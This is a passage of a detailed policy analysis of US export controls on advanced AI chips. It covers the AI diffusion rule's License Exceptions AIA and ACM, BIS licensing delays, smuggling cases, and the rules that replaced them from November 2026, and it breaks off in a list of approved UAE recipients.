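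In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left designers in destinations where advanced chips require a license with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. It wanted to oversee companies from those destinations that use advanced chip production in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Such designers could only ever rely on the transistor counts, so the counts must be what BIS restricted.

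TSMC reacted quickly. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the company would halt some work for Chinese designers at 16 nanometers and below unless they obtained US licenses. Most could use only the older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

The same rule also added Singapore to the destinations that need a license, so the Singaporean start-up may now have trouble ordering even a modest chip for cameras or cars. In 2025, a count by TSMC would have been enough to clear that chip. Approved status has therefore become more valuable to Singaporean designers, even those with no plans to make AI chips.

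## Would the exceptions have kept trusted trade easy and diversion hard?

AIA would have kept trade fairly easy for buyers that clearly qualified. The paperwork for an order would probably have taken a few hours at most, while BIS took about two months on average to process a license application in 2025.

AIA would have done much less to stop diversion. A smuggler could have signed the required certificate as easily as an honest buyer, and BIS did not have to check the signer or visit the data center before the chips arrived. ACM required no certificate, only counts of the items entering and leaving each facility. Both exceptions would probably have helped investigators after a diversion more than they would have prevented one.

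### One order by three routes

Suppose an American company sells 2,000 H100s to a Dutch cloud company with no foreign parent. The order totals about 31,600,000 TPP, well below AIA's reporting threshold. The table compares how the sale would have worked in 2024, under AIA, and under the AI diffusion rule without AIA.

| | NLR, as in 2024 | AIA | Individual license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control paperwork, apart from the customs filing | ECCN on the invoice | ECCN, one-time certificate from the buyer, written notice with each shipment | Application with a purchase order and the total TPP |
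| Wait for BIS | None | None | 62 days on average in 2025, for all kinds of goods |
| Seller's main legal risks | Misclassifying the chips or ignoring signs of a prohibited buyer | The same, plus a buyer that fails the headquarters test or missing paperwork | An inaccurate application or a breach of the license's terms |

In the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that a license application takes 29.6 minutes, a submission under a license exception takes 1.5 hours on average, and a customs filing takes 3 minutes. At those rates, the 800 extra submissions BIS expected would have taken about 395 hours if all were license applications and 1,200 hours if all were submissions under exceptions.

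These figures are a poor guide to how much work AIA required. The 1.5 hours is an average for all license exceptions, and BIS noted that these exceptions rarely require a submission. Half an hour for a license application can hardly include tracing a buyer's owners, which both routes required.

AIA's main advantage was that the seller did not have to wait. If the Dutch company had ordered chips every month for a year, the seller would have needed one certificate and twelve short notices. With individual licenses tied to purchase orders, the same trade could have required twelve applications, each with its own wait.

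The legal risk was greater under AIA than under NLR. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of the transaction for shipping without the required authorization, even if it was an honest mistake. *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by the American AI developer Anthropic, put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. At that price, the Dutch order would cost about $47 million, and the maximum fine would be about $94 million.

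A seller that missed the Dutch company's Swiss parent would have broken no rule in 2024, but under AIA the sale would have been an unlicensed export, even if the chips never left the Netherlands. A license would have given the seller BIS's approval of that particular buyer, as long as the application was accurate. So some cautious sellers might have applied for a license when they were unsure who owned a buyer, and accepted the delay.

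### How long licenses took in 2025 and 2026

BIS must decide a license application or refer it to the president within 90 days. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the stages. BIS has nine days for a first review, other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and committees settle any disagreement. The clock stops in a few situations, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

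The average processing time was 38 days in fiscal year 2023. It rose to 60 days in calendar year 2024 and 62 days in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. Most of the increase came before the current administration took office in January 2025, although its critics often compare the 2023 and 2025 figures, as the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) does.

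The official average excludes applications that BIS has not yet processed. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, down from nearly 38,000 in fiscal year 2023. It began pausing many reviews around February 5, 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). In July 2026, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released a letter citing reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely.

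Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026, gives several possible causes for a drop in processed licenses. BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, since 2024. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, had insisted on being able to review and block nearly every license. Another person familiar with BIS's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog and attributed the drop partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications.

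Surveys of exporters suggest much longer waits. In the CSIS survey, 56 percent of respondents reported average review times of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported more than 300. The US-China Business Council, whose members do business in China, found that some applications had been pending for one to two years.

These results are weak evidence about sales to allies. CSIS had only 31 substantive responses, collected through trade associations with an interest in the subject, and could not separate allied destinations from China. Companies that listed China as a main export market reported a median review of 210 days. The median for the other companies was 135 days, but there were only seven of them.

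In the figure most relevant to AIA, chip licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to the chip industry's own data, reported by Bloomberg. The person familiar with BIS replied that chips going to allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. That is broadly right for ordinary sales, though it leaves out Chinese-owned buyers in allied countries. The 76-day average therefore probably reflects a small group of unusually sensitive cases.

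Without AIA, the worldwide requirement would have added every ordinary allied order to the same queue. These applications would have been easier for BIS to approve, but there would have been many more of them. A wait of two to three months is a reasonable guess.

AIA would also have kept working during a licensing pause, because the seller did not need BIS to act. A large order from a Dutch company with a Swiss parent would not have had that protection. In April 2026, two members of Congress proposed making BIS decide applications within 90 days, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. That would help companies with the longest waits, but a 90-day decision would still be slower than a same-day shipment under AIA.

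### What industry objected to

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 comments on the rule by mid-May 2025. The best-known corporate criticism came earlier and was mostly about parts of the rule other than the exceptions. Nvidia and Oracle attacked its overall scope in January, and Microsoft asked the government in February to drop the limits on how many chips each country could buy.

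The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wanted ACM to cover repair and refurbishment as well as production. This is a strong objection, because if BIS trusted a Malaysian plant to assemble a server, it gained little security by requiring a license before the same plant could repair it.

The association also objected to ACM's requirement to keep facility records for shipments between a parent company and its subsidiaries, and pointed out that License Exception ENC has no such requirement. But ENC covers a lot of software, which a company can copy without shipping anything. Chips are physical goods that employees of a subsidiary could steal or sell, so counting them makes more sense. The extra cost would probably have been small for a large company that already tracks its inventory.

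Another complaint was that BIS had not defined "headquartered" or given companies a way to confirm where their headquarters was for export control purposes. If a cloud company was registered in the Netherlands but its executives worked in Dubai, a seller could have used AIA only if the company's headquarters was considered to be in the Netherlands, and the seller would have borne the risk of guessing wrong. A definition would have removed much of that risk without making diversion easier.

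The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that BIS would count the same chips against several countries' caps as they moved through production. In its hypothetical example, chips with a combined TPP of 0.9 million add 2.7 million to the national totals. Because ACM shipments did not count toward the caps, this repeated counting would have affected only chips shipped under individual licenses.

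Some critics of the rule wanted to keep the exceptions. TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, told the commerce secretary that the rule's limits could shrink the market for American chips, but it listed AIA and ACM among the rule's "positive aspects". It also asked for more targeted controls. If BIS had responded by dropping the worldwide license requirement, ordinary allied buyers would again have needed neither a license nor an exception, so AIA would have had no purpose for chips.

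Industry groups also complained about how BIS had written the rule. In January 2025, the National Foreign Trade Council (2025) and other associations asked the president to stop issuing last-minute regulations without consulting industry. BIS had delayed compliance by four months so that companies could study the rule and comment on it, but it did not have to fix mistakes before the deadline, even if companies pointed them out. Earlier consultation might have caught some of AIA's drafting errors, such as the conflicting instructions on when to submit certificates.

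Anthropic urged the government not to pause the rule, arguing that Chinese companies were quickly setting up shell companies in third countries and that a worldwide license requirement would make this harder. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in limiting their access to chips, just as chip companies have an interest in selling more chips. Anthropic's argument supports the license requirement more than AIA's certificate, which let a buyer avoid the license review.

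### What a signature adds without an inspection

The law already required most of what the buyer promised under AIA. For example, under the worldwide requirement, a Dutch company needed authorization to resell its H100s to a company in Brazil even if it had made no such promise. The main new obligation was the limit on renting computing power to train the most advanced closed models.

Even so, the certificate could have prevented some careless sales. Data centers often replace their chips after a few years and sell the old ones. A Dutch company that had signed the certificate would have been more likely to know that it could not simply sell them to a broker in Dubai.

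The certificate would not have stopped a buyer that planned to break its promise. BIS could have checked a site after delivery, but AIA never required a visit. Because the buyer signed only once, BIS also had no regular occasion to ask whether the chips were still there.

A seller's knowledge of its customer may be a better safeguard. In its comments on small orders, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that the company supplying a data center usually knows who will use the equipment, because it has to understand the site's network and power needs. Such a supplier might notice that a supposed data center in Rotterdam had no suitable power connection. A distributor selling boxed servers would be less likely to notice, and might ask fewer questions if it had a signed certificate on file.

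### Could smugglers have used AIA or ACM?

In 2025, Singapore prosecutors brought a fraud case involving $390 million of servers, accusing three men of deceiving suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Anthropic described the case as an alleged scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

The buyers could not have used AIA because Singapore was not a Tier 1 destination. They might have tried to use ACM by claiming to be a distributor that would store the servers before selling them. If the servers were for a customer in China, the shipment would have breached ACM's condition that the finished items go to customers outside D:5 and Macau. If the buyers had said they would run the servers themselves, ACM would not have applied.

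The Low Processing Performance exception would not have covered the whole trade either, at least for a single buyer in one year. At Anthropic's price, $390 million would buy about 16,600 H100s, roughly ten times the yearly limit. The real number was probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts, but still far over the limit. The suppliers would therefore have needed a license, which they did not need to sell to an ordinary Singaporean company in 2024, and BIS could have examined the buyer before delivery.

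A similar scheme in Japan would have been easier. A front company with a hidden Chinese parent could have signed the AIA certificate and received the servers without BIS review. The company would have failed the headquarters test from the start and broken its promise when it sent the servers to China, but the supplier might not have discovered either. An order of 16,600 H100s would have been just over the threshold for sending the certificate to BIS, but two front companies could have stayed below it by splitting the order.

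The second case began inside the United States. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what they were shipping and that it was going to China.

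Neither exception could have authorized those exports, because both excluded China. AIA would not have required a certificate for the original purchase, which was a domestic sale. Prosecutors also accused others in the network of using straw buyers and claiming that chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. For a supposed customer in Taiwan, someone would have had to sign a false certificate to use AIA. For one in Thailand, the supplier would have needed ACM, the small-order exception or a license.

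Smugglers have also used a Tier 1 destination. In an older case that Anthropic cited, a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China between August 2020 and August 2023. But those chips were worth about $226 each, compared with more than $23,000 for an H100, so they were almost certainly not the data center chips that AIA covered.

### Certificates and records as evidence

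The best argument for the certificate is that it would have made violations easier to prove. A company that had signed one could hardly claim not to know the resale rules, and investigators would also have had the signer's name.

The Singapore case somewhat supports this argument, because the prosecution depends on what the buyers told their suppliers. It also shows that suppliers were already getting assurances from customers without AIA. The certificate would have made them more uniform and tied them to specific US rules.

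This kind of liability works best against companies with something to lose, such as a large German cloud provider that wants to keep its access to American chips. But a front company can close after one delivery, and its owners may be in a country that will not extradite them to the United States. The threat of penalties would then fall mainly on the seller, which might check new customers more carefully as a result.

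ACM's records could also have helped investigators narrow their search for diverted servers. Suppose a supplier sends 500 servers to a distributor's warehouse in Malaysia in January. In July, the supplier's records show that 300 have left, but the distributor can name customers for only 200. The supplier then knows that 100 servers are unaccounted for, and investigators know which warehouse and which six months to examine. But the servers could have been in China since February, and a dishonest distributor could have invented customers for them.

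BIS would still have had to request the records and check them. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the resources to enforce the rule, and Anthropic, on the other side of the debate, asked the government to give BIS more money for enforcement. BIS's budget rose by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026, according to the Transport Topics report, with most of the increase going to enforcement jobs rather than licensing. That division of money would have suited AIA, because the exception would have given BIS fewer applications to review and more promises to check.

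### What enforcement would have tested

BIS never enforced the worldwide requirement, so no one knows how many AIA certificates would have been false or how often BIS would have checked them. It is also unclear how strictly BIS would have treated honest mistakes about a buyer's headquarters. Heavy fines for such mistakes could have pushed sellers back toward individual licenses and made AIA much less convenient in practice.

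The effect on smuggling routes is just as uncertain. Many front companies might have moved from Singapore and Malaysia to Tier 1 destinations, where they could buy large numbers of chips with a signature. But the cost of setting up a convincing business in Japan or Germany, under governments that BIS considered good at preventing diversion, might have kept most of them away. Even a sharp rise in orders from new Japanese companies would not have shown that smugglers had moved there, because demand for AI chips from honest buyers was also growing quickly.

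## Were the exceptions ever in force?

Both exceptions were legally in effect from January 13, 2025, but few companies had any reason to use them. Companies did not have to comply with the worldwide license requirement until May 15, and on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the requirement. The exceptions and the requirement stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, though most sellers could ignore the requirement.

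A rule can be "in force" in three senses. It is effective once it is part of the regulations. Companies must follow it from its compliance date, which can be later. The agency enforces it by investigating and penalizing companies that break it. The table shows whether the worldwide requirement was in force in each sense.

| Period | Was it in the regulations? | Did companies have to comply? | Did BIS enforce it? |
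|---|---|---|---|
| January 13 to May 14, 2025 | Yes | Not yet | No |
| May 15, 2025, to November 18, 2026 | Yes | On paper | Only for some buyers and destinations that had needed licenses before 2025 |
| From November 19, 2026 | No | No | No |

### January to May 2025

The AI diffusion rule took effect the day BIS released it, a week before the change of administration. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* pointed out that the new administration could change the rule before companies had to comply. Until May 15, a seller could ship H100s to a Dutch company as NLR (no license required), so it didn't need to ask the buyer for an AIA certificate.

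The government did prepare for companies to use the exceptions. On January 28, 2025, the Census Bureau announced customs filing codes for AIA (C73) and ACM (C74) in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025). The electronic filing system would reject a filing that combined either code with the wrong country or ECCN.

The Census Bureau allowed C73 only for Tier 1 destinations, although AIA also let Tier 1 companies receive model weights in most other countries. An American developer shipping a drive of model weights to its own data center in Brazil could not have entered C73. This would rarely have mattered, because exporters normally make no customs filing for data they send over the internet.

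ACM could have been useful from the start in places like Vietnam, where chips already needed a license. But the temporary general license covered most of the same work there until the end of 2025, so companies had little reason to switch.

### The May 2025 announcement

Two days before the compliance date, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement later.

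BIS's first reason was that the new requirements would have burdened companies and stifled innovation. Its second was that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." The second reason did not apply to the 18 foreign Tier 1 destinations, where AIA was available.

The web version of the announcement described the rescission as "announced," while a PDF version dated a day earlier described it as "initiated." The PDF was more accurate, because a press release could not remove the regulation and BIS still had to publish a rule in the Federal Register.

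Rescinding the rule took much longer than the announcement suggested. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had described that project as rescinding "portions" of the AI diffusion rule, so BIS may already have planned to keep some of it. The law firm Miller Chevalier noted in its mid-2026 review of export controls that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

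### A rule on the books that most sellers could ignore

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the non-enforcement policy at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. An agency must send a new rule to Congress and GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) concluded that the policy was a rule subject to this requirement, but BIS had not submitted it.

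The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that the policy covered every company and effectively suspended the rule's requirements, including those for license exceptions. It also quoted the department's prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties." GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final and did not need to go to Congress.

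GAO found that the AI diffusion rule was still legally in effect but that its rights and obligations "no longer function in practice." That description fits the worldwide license requirement better than the exceptions. An agency that stops enforcing a rule overlooks violations but does not necessarily cancel the permissions the rule grants, so a seller that met all the conditions of License Exception AIA in 2026 could probably still have relied on it.

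A seller that shipped H100s to a Dutch company as NLR (no license required) on June 2, 2025, would have needed a license or an exception under the printed regulations, and BIS has five years to bring a case. The law firm Pillsbury raised this time limit after GAO's decision and advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule. BIS was very unlikely to penalize a seller for following the agency's own announcement, but a certificate from the Dutch buyer would have removed most of the remaining risk.

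Baker McKenzie, another law firm, was less concerned, and wrote that GAO's finding did not change the position of companies exporting under the older rules. This was a sound prediction of what BIS would do, since BIS kept applying its policy. Pillsbury's advice addressed a less likely problem, a later policy change that applied to past shipments.

### What happened to the headquarters requirement

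The 2023 license requirement for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau was originally in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025, BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement. A separate rule for Chinese-owned buyers seemed unnecessary if every foreign buyer needed a license or an exception.

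The move caused a problem once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. Section 744.23 no longer covered a sale of H100s to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, and BIS had said it would not enforce the rule that had put the requirement in section 742.6. The requirement for less powerful 3A090.b chips had stayed in section 744.23, so an exporter could be more certain that it needed a license for the weaker chips than for the stronger ones.

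On May 31, 2026, BIS responded in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed a license for these buyers. BIS wrote that this requirement "predates the AI Diffusion Rule" and so was not affected by the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and ".z" items containing the chips.

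The reasoning makes sense as policy, but its legal basis is awkward. BIS based the continuing requirement on section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which the AI diffusion rule had rewritten to cover the whole world, so it was applying that rule's text to one group of buyers but not to most others. Baker McKenzie described the result as a return to the 2023 requirement in section 744.23, but exporters needed a license under either interpretation.

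Neither AIA nor ACM covered exports to these buyers, because the buyers failed both headquarters tests. In the guidance, BIS referred exporters to the exceptions listed in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii), which include ACM, but exporters also had to meet ACM's own terms. NAC was still a possible option for some gaming cards.

### Data centers that already had the chips

The guidance created a risk for companies that had bought chips during the previous year. The EAR's General Prohibition 10 bars a company from using, storing or servicing an item that it knows was supplied in violation of the export rules. For example, a data center in Malaysia with a Chinese parent company might have had to shut down its servers.

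BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips "until further notice," provided they complied with the rest of the EAR. BIS did not define "bona fide" or extend the relief to new purchases.

BIS offered no similar assurance to sellers. It only told them where to find the procedure for reporting their own violations. A distributor that had sold chips to the Malaysian data center in late 2025 could therefore face a penalty for the sale, even though BIS allowed the chips to stay in use.

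The guidance also left open whether a company could have more than one "ultimate parent company," a question that Baker McKenzie noted exporters had asked since 2023. The answer matters most for joint ventures. In one passage, BIS referred to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" in D:5 or Macau, which could mean that one Chinese parent among several was enough.

### Had there been a gap?

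BIS described the guidance as clarifying a requirement that had applied since 2023, but others thought it closed a loophole. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters reported that BIS acted after an unsigned paper circulated in Washington warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened." Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without a license.

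Administration officials apparently also disagreed among themselves over whether the policy had left a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. Tech Times put the gap at nearly 18 months, but about 12 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

The best evidence for BIS's position predates the dispute. In a January 15, 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS wrote that it "maintains" its presumption of denial for buyers who are outside D:5 countries and Macau but whose headquarters or parent is in one of them. A presumption of denial only matters if a license is required, so BIS apparently thought these buyers needed one. But this was one sentence in a rule about how BIS reviews applications, and an exporter could easily have missed it.

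The 2025 announcement suggests otherwise. BIS criticized the AI diffusion rule's "new requirements," which fits its later explanation, but Kessler's instruction not to enforce the rule made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers. The regulations required a license for sales to those buyers throughout, but BIS had not made that clear to the public. A company that sold chips to them without a license that year would have had a plausible excuse but no legal right to make the sale.

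It is unclear how many chips went through. One unnamed chip industry source told Reuters the number was in the hundreds of thousands, and McGuire thought the purchases were "very likely at scale." For comparison, 200,000 H100s would be four times the three-year cap that the AI diffusion rule set for a country in the middle group. Nobody has published sales records to support the source's estimate.

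Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it because the Commerce Department had separately sent it a letter requiring a license. BIS uses such letters to impose requirements on particular companies. Direct sales by Nvidia are therefore unlikely, but server makers or distributors that had not received a letter could still have made sales.

McGuire also said that BIS had left open a second loophole, in the checks that foundries make on their customers. The loophole probably exists because the foundry rule requires TSMC to presume that a chip is a 3A090.a item, and that presumption has little effect if a 3A090.a chip can go to the customer's country without a license. TSMC would then not need ACM to send the chip to a front company in Malaysia that hid its Chinese parent, so ACM's condition on the designer would not apply.

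### Did Saudi Arabia and Vietnam still need licenses?

BIS's statements were less clear about Country Groups D:1 and D:4. The AI diffusion rule had also merged the 2023 license requirement for most of these destinations, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, into its worldwide license requirement.

Baker McKenzie read the May 2026 guidance to mean that BIS was not enforcing the license requirement for destinations outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. On that reading, a Saudi company could buy H100s without a license, which it could not do in 2024. The reading is fair because BIS mentioned no other exception to its non-enforcement policy.

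But it fits poorly with BIS's reasoning. The requirement for Saudi Arabia also predated the AI diffusion rule, so the same argument should have preserved it. BIS said it was answering a question about buyers *outside* the destinations that had needed a license before the rule, which suggests that it saw no doubt about the destinations themselves.

BIS's actions also suggest that sellers still needed a license to ship advanced chips to the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized exports of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati AI company G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain. In July 2026, BIS issued a rule giving G42 license-free access to advanced American AI technology, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Neither step would have served much purpose if sellers had not needed a license.

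Morrison Foerster wrote that the November 2026 rule "restores" the earlier license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5. The word probably refers to the text of the regulation, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the worldwide requirement with a list of destinations, and doesn't mean that the earlier requirements had lapsed. Hardly anyone thought sellers could ship H100s freely to China, which is in D:5, in the meantime. In the rule's summary, the bureau likewise described the licenses for Malaysia and four other countries as an addition to "current license requirements."

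In practice, exporters therefore probably still needed licenses for D:1 and D:4 destinations. Relying on the broader reading would have been a serious risk.

### Did any company use AIA or ACM?

There is no public evidence that any company used either exception before November 2026. BIS and the Census Bureau have not published figures for codes C73 and C74, and no company is known to have announced that it relied on either exception.

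Companies may have used the exceptions without leaving public evidence. A shipment from Taiwan to Germany involves no American customs filing, so even complete figures for the two codes would miss much of the trade. Sellers would have kept most AIA certificates in their own files, and ACM's facility records went to BIS only on request.

AIA would have appealed mainly to cautious sellers that wanted protection against a later policy change. ACM is more likely to have been used, especially after the temporary general license expired at the end of 2025. In early 2026, an American designer that wanted to test H100-class chips in Vietnam could no longer use that license and could not be sure that BIS had stopped requiring a license for Vietnam. ACM let the designer send the chips to a privately controlled plant without first determining whether BIS still required one.

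## What permits the same shipments since November 2026?

Most covered chips can again ship to the 18 foreign Tier 1 destinations without a license, under the designation NLR (no license required). A Dutch or Japanese company can buy H100s this way, as it could in 2024, and its supplier needs no certificate. The November 2026 rule removed both the worldwide license requirement and License Exception AIA.

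The rule kept ACM, which now matters only where a license is still required. More places require one than in 2024, because the rule added a license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also created a control on data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and that control applies in allied countries too.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

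The most detailed list of the changes to part 740 of the EAR is in an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). According to Gayed, BIS eliminated AIA and left section 740.27 empty, marked "reserved". It also deleted supplement no. 5, which held the Tier 1 list, and the Low Processing Performance exception for small orders, and ended the validated end user program for data centers.

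Without the Tier 1 list, the chip rules no longer name the destinations that BIS trusts. A seller instead checks whether one of these license requirements applies:

- The chips are going to Macau or to a country that needed a license under the 2023 rule, which drew on Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.
- They are going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.
- The recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever the recipient is.
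- They are for a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to such companies.

If none of these and none of the EAR's general bans on particular users and uses apply, the seller can ship the chips as NLR (no license required).

BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster pointed out. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to Germany is therefore still subject to the EAR, even though it usually needs no license. This gives BIS a basis for controlling what happens to the chip later, such as the German owner selling it to a Chinese-owned company or renting it out.

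The rule has a 30-day saving clause for shipments that were already on their way when it took effect. A shipment that meets the clause's conditions and left for Malaysia as NLR before November 19 has until about December 19 to arrive.

### Where manufacturers still need ACM

An exception is useful only where a license is required. A foundry that sends finished dies from Taiwan to a packaging plant in Japan no longer needs ACM, because Japan is not on any of the lists. If the plant is in Malaysia, the foundry needs either ACM or a license.

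ACM's terms support this reading. The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in 2025 excludes Country Group D:5 and Macau but none of the five newly controlled countries. But BIS rewrote much of part 740 in November 2026, so an exporter would be wise to check the current wording of section 740.28 before relying on the exception.

BIS did not explain in its summary of the November 2026 rule why it kept ACM. It probably did so because, under the new requirement, each movement of chips into or between Malaysian packaging plants would otherwise have needed an individual license. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) describes Malaysia and Thailand as part of complex networks for making and moving electronics.

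It is unclear whether ACM covers repairs, and this has become a practical problem again. From May 2025 until the new rule, BIS did not enforce any license requirement when an ordinary German company returned a faulty server to its Malaysian manufacturer.

The storage provision is a more serious weakness. BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. But under ACM's 2025 terms, a privately controlled distributor in Singapore can receive covered chips for storage, and the supplier does not have to tell BIS about the shipment.

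BIS could have limited this risk by requiring a license for storage in the five countries while leaving ACM in place for factories. That would have burdened honest distributors, including the many in Singapore, a regional center for technology distribution.

### One chip from Taiwan to Germany

The table follows the same chip as before, from the foundry to a German cloud company, with the same assumptions about the companies. The third column assumes that ACM's terms are the same as in 2025.

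| Movement | Is a license required now? | What permits it now | What would have permitted it under the AI diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished dies, from Taiwan to a Taiwanese-owned packaging plant in Malaysia | Yes | ACM | ACM |
| Packaged chips, from that plant to a second Malaysian plant for testing | Yes | ACM | ACM |
| Tested chips, from Malaysia to a server plant in Mexico | No | NLR | ACM |
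| Servers, from Mexico to a warehouse in the Netherlands | No | NLR | ACM, or AIA with a certificate |
| Servers, from the Netherlands to a German cloud company that will run them | No, unless the data center control applies | NLR | AIA with a certificate |

Only the two shipments to Malaysia still need an exception. If the designer had the servers built in Thailand instead of Mexico, the shipment there would need ACM as well. If it had the chips packaged in Taiwan and the servers built in Mexico, every shipment could go as NLR. The November 2026 rule therefore gives designers a small reason to keep packaging out of the five countries, but ACM's conditions are light enough that cost and capacity will usually matter more.

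### American buyers in the five countries

The new requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. An American cloud company can therefore buy 20,000 H100s for a data center in Malaysia without a license. Section 743.10 of the EAR sets the reporting terms. Gayed writes that the reports are monthly and that the first cycle began on December 1, 2026.

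This is an exclusion from the license requirement, not a license exception, but it works much like AIA. In both cases BIS imposed a new requirement and exempted a group of trusted buyers from it in the same document. Gayed presents the exclusion as part of a large deregulation. That is fair relative to the text of the AI diffusion rule, but the change is a tightening compared with actual practice, because in 2024 American companies could buy chips for Singapore or Brazil without a license or monthly reports.

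The exclusion covers companies from fewer countries than AIA did, but it applies in places where AIA did not. AIA treated Dutch and American companies alike, and neither could use it for a data center in Brazil. Now only the American company can receive chips there without a license. The validated end user program for data centers has also ended, so the Dutch company cannot apply for a standing approval and must seek individual licenses.

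BIS will probably learn more from the exclusion than it would have from AIA. Under AIA, it would have received one certificate, and only for a buyer of about 16,000 H100s or more. Under the exclusion, it gets monthly reports of sales in countries where it is worried about diversion. But the reports come from the seller, and they cover the buyers BIS considers least risky. For other buyers in the five countries, BIS gets its information from license applications.

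The exclusion is worded as loosely as AIA's provision for model weights. Read literally, it covers companies headquartered in the United States *or* with an ultimate parent headquartered there. A company headquartered in Texas with a Singaporean parent would seem to qualify for chips in Singapore, although the parent would need a license to buy the same chips. A Texas company with a Chinese parent would not benefit, because the separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers would still apply.

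Some manufacturers can use either the exclusion or ACM. An American-owned packaging plant in Penang could receive dies under the exclusion, with the sender filing monthly reports, or under ACM, with the sender keeping its own records. Many senders will probably prefer ACM for that reason. BIS would then have less information about these shipments than about sales to American data centers in the same country. That is defensible if BIS thinks chips are harder to divert from a factory than from a data center, but it did not make that argument in its summary.

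It is also unclear how well the five countries match the actual risk. Bureaucracy Times noted that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. The Singapore fraud case and the reports of Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia give some support for choosing those two countries, but there is much less public evidence about Brazil.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements on chips, import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The warning does not exempt allies. If Commerce added the Netherlands, Dutch manufacturers could use ACM, but Dutch cloud companies would no longer have AIA as a fallback.

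### Named recipients in the United Arab Emirates

For the United Arab Emirates, which is in Country Group D:4, BIS published a list of approved recipients in July 2026. The list is in *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, and in late August 2026 it had three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors;
- the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42; and
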